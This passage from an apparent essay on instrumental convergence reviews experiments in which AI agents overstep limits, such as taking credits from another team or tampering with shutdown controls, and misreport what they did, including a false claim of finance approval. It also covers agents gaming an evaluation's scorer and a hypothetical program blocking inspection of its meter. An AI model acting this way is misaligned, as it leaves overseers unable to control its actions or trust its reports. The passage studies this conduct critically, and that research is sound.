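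The most direct test of an instrumental motive compares useful and useless shortcuts. The policy permitted the shortcut in both versions. The reported differences imply that agents took it in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped and about 1 of 210 when it didn't, so they weren't simply using every tool they found. But because the shortcut was allowed, this comparison doesn't show why agents break rules. Testing that would also require a version with a forbidden, useless shortcut, which the experiment didn't include.

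Higher stakes had no effect, but an expected-utility maximiser could behave the same way. Suppose finishing the job is worth 100 points to an agent, and breaking the policy loses it 120. When the approved procedure is open, following it scores 100 and the shortcut scores −20. Doubling the value of finishing raises these scores to 200 and 80, so the agent still follows the procedure. If the procedure is blocked, the agent can only stop, which scores 0, or take the shortcut. At ordinary stakes the shortcut scores −20, so the agent stops. At double stakes it scores 80, so the agent takes it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only in versions where the approved procedure was open, so they couldn't have detected this trade-off.

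They also used language models to review the records of all 86 cases, and found a shortcut aimed at finishing the job in 83 of them. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before acting. In one budget job, scaling back services still left a shortfall of 500 credits. The model GLM-5.1 took the missing credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the job unfinished.

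Some agents gave false accounts of what they had done. One said finance had approved an unauthorised transfer, and another changed the shutdown controls and then claimed it hadn't. The researchers don't treat these statements as proof of deliberate deception, and found no evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

In Thorstad's terms, the experiment gives some support to Goal Pursuit but doesn't test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents sought means that were useful for short tasks people had given them. The experiment doesn't show whether they would seek similar means for other goals, over longer periods, or when doing so would cause much more harm to other people.

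### How the behaviour changes during training

If training strengthens a model's tendency to pursue useful means, we should see that tendency grow during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding problems.

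The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, copying themselves, deceiving people and similar acts. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behaviour in question.

| Stage of training | Responses that showed the behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After learning preferred answers | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
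| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the later increase was six scenarios, which could easily be chance. The fall is better supported. A larger model from the same family also showed a fall, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end, although the researchers didn't test the stages in between.

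These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of them on average, but on only 55.3% at the peak. GPT-4o labelled 46.1% of the responses at the peak as showing the behaviour, so a judge whose labels were unrelated to GPT-4o's could have agreed with it up to about 54% of the time. We therefore know very little about the height of the peak. Agreement was much higher at the end, at 88.2%.

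The study also scores only what a model writes, so a model that learned to stop writing about evading shutdown might be less inclined to evade it or just less inclined to mention it. Still, the result counts against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more of this behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checkable problems in mathematics and coding give a model little reason to learn about acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Training an agent on long tasks, where doing these things would help, might have a different effect.

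### Other explanations for the same behaviour

An agent can take a useful shortcut because it misunderstood its instructions, without having planned the shortcut from a utility function. In earlier experiments, language models working on mathematics problems often sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that traced much of this to unclear instructions. Their own results partly support this explanation. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, on three jobs with the approved procedure blocked, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did stating the policy in the prompt or giving agents an approved way to report that they were stuck. Confusion can't easily explain the remaining cases in which an agent acknowledged the rule and then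 broke it.

Role-play is a greater problem for tests that use dramatic stories. In one of the 76 scenarios in the OLMo-3 study, the model has a boss who may replace it and cares only about results. A model that responds by hiding bad news may be continuing the story as such stories usually go. This is less likely in the office jobs. The researchers found that an agent clearly mentioned it might be in a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, and in 10 of those it didn't take the shortcut. However, an agent could suspect a test without writing that it did.

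Learned habits are harder to rule out. Training rewards agents for finishing jobs, so an agent may have learned to keep trying tools until one works. An agent with that habit would try the approved procedure first, turn to the shortcut when the procedure failed, and rarely take a shortcut that did nothing. A better test would use a means whose value the agent had to calculate. The reservoir program builds a second turbine when three years remain but not when two remain. An agent that had only learned to invest in equipment would build it in both cases, while one that worked backward from the outcome would build it only when three years remained.

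An agent might also be seeking a high score rather than the result the score is supposed to measure. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an inquiry conducted with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents were trying to get false solutions past the evaluation's scorer.

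An agent that seeks a high score can still have a utility function, because its utility can depend on the score. But seeking a score changes which actions are useful. Suppose the reservoir program values a high reading on the energy meter instead of the energy itself, and it can lock the meter at its maximum by using 5 units. Draining the wetland would then add nothing to its utility, but the program would have a reason to keep the owners from inspecting the meter.
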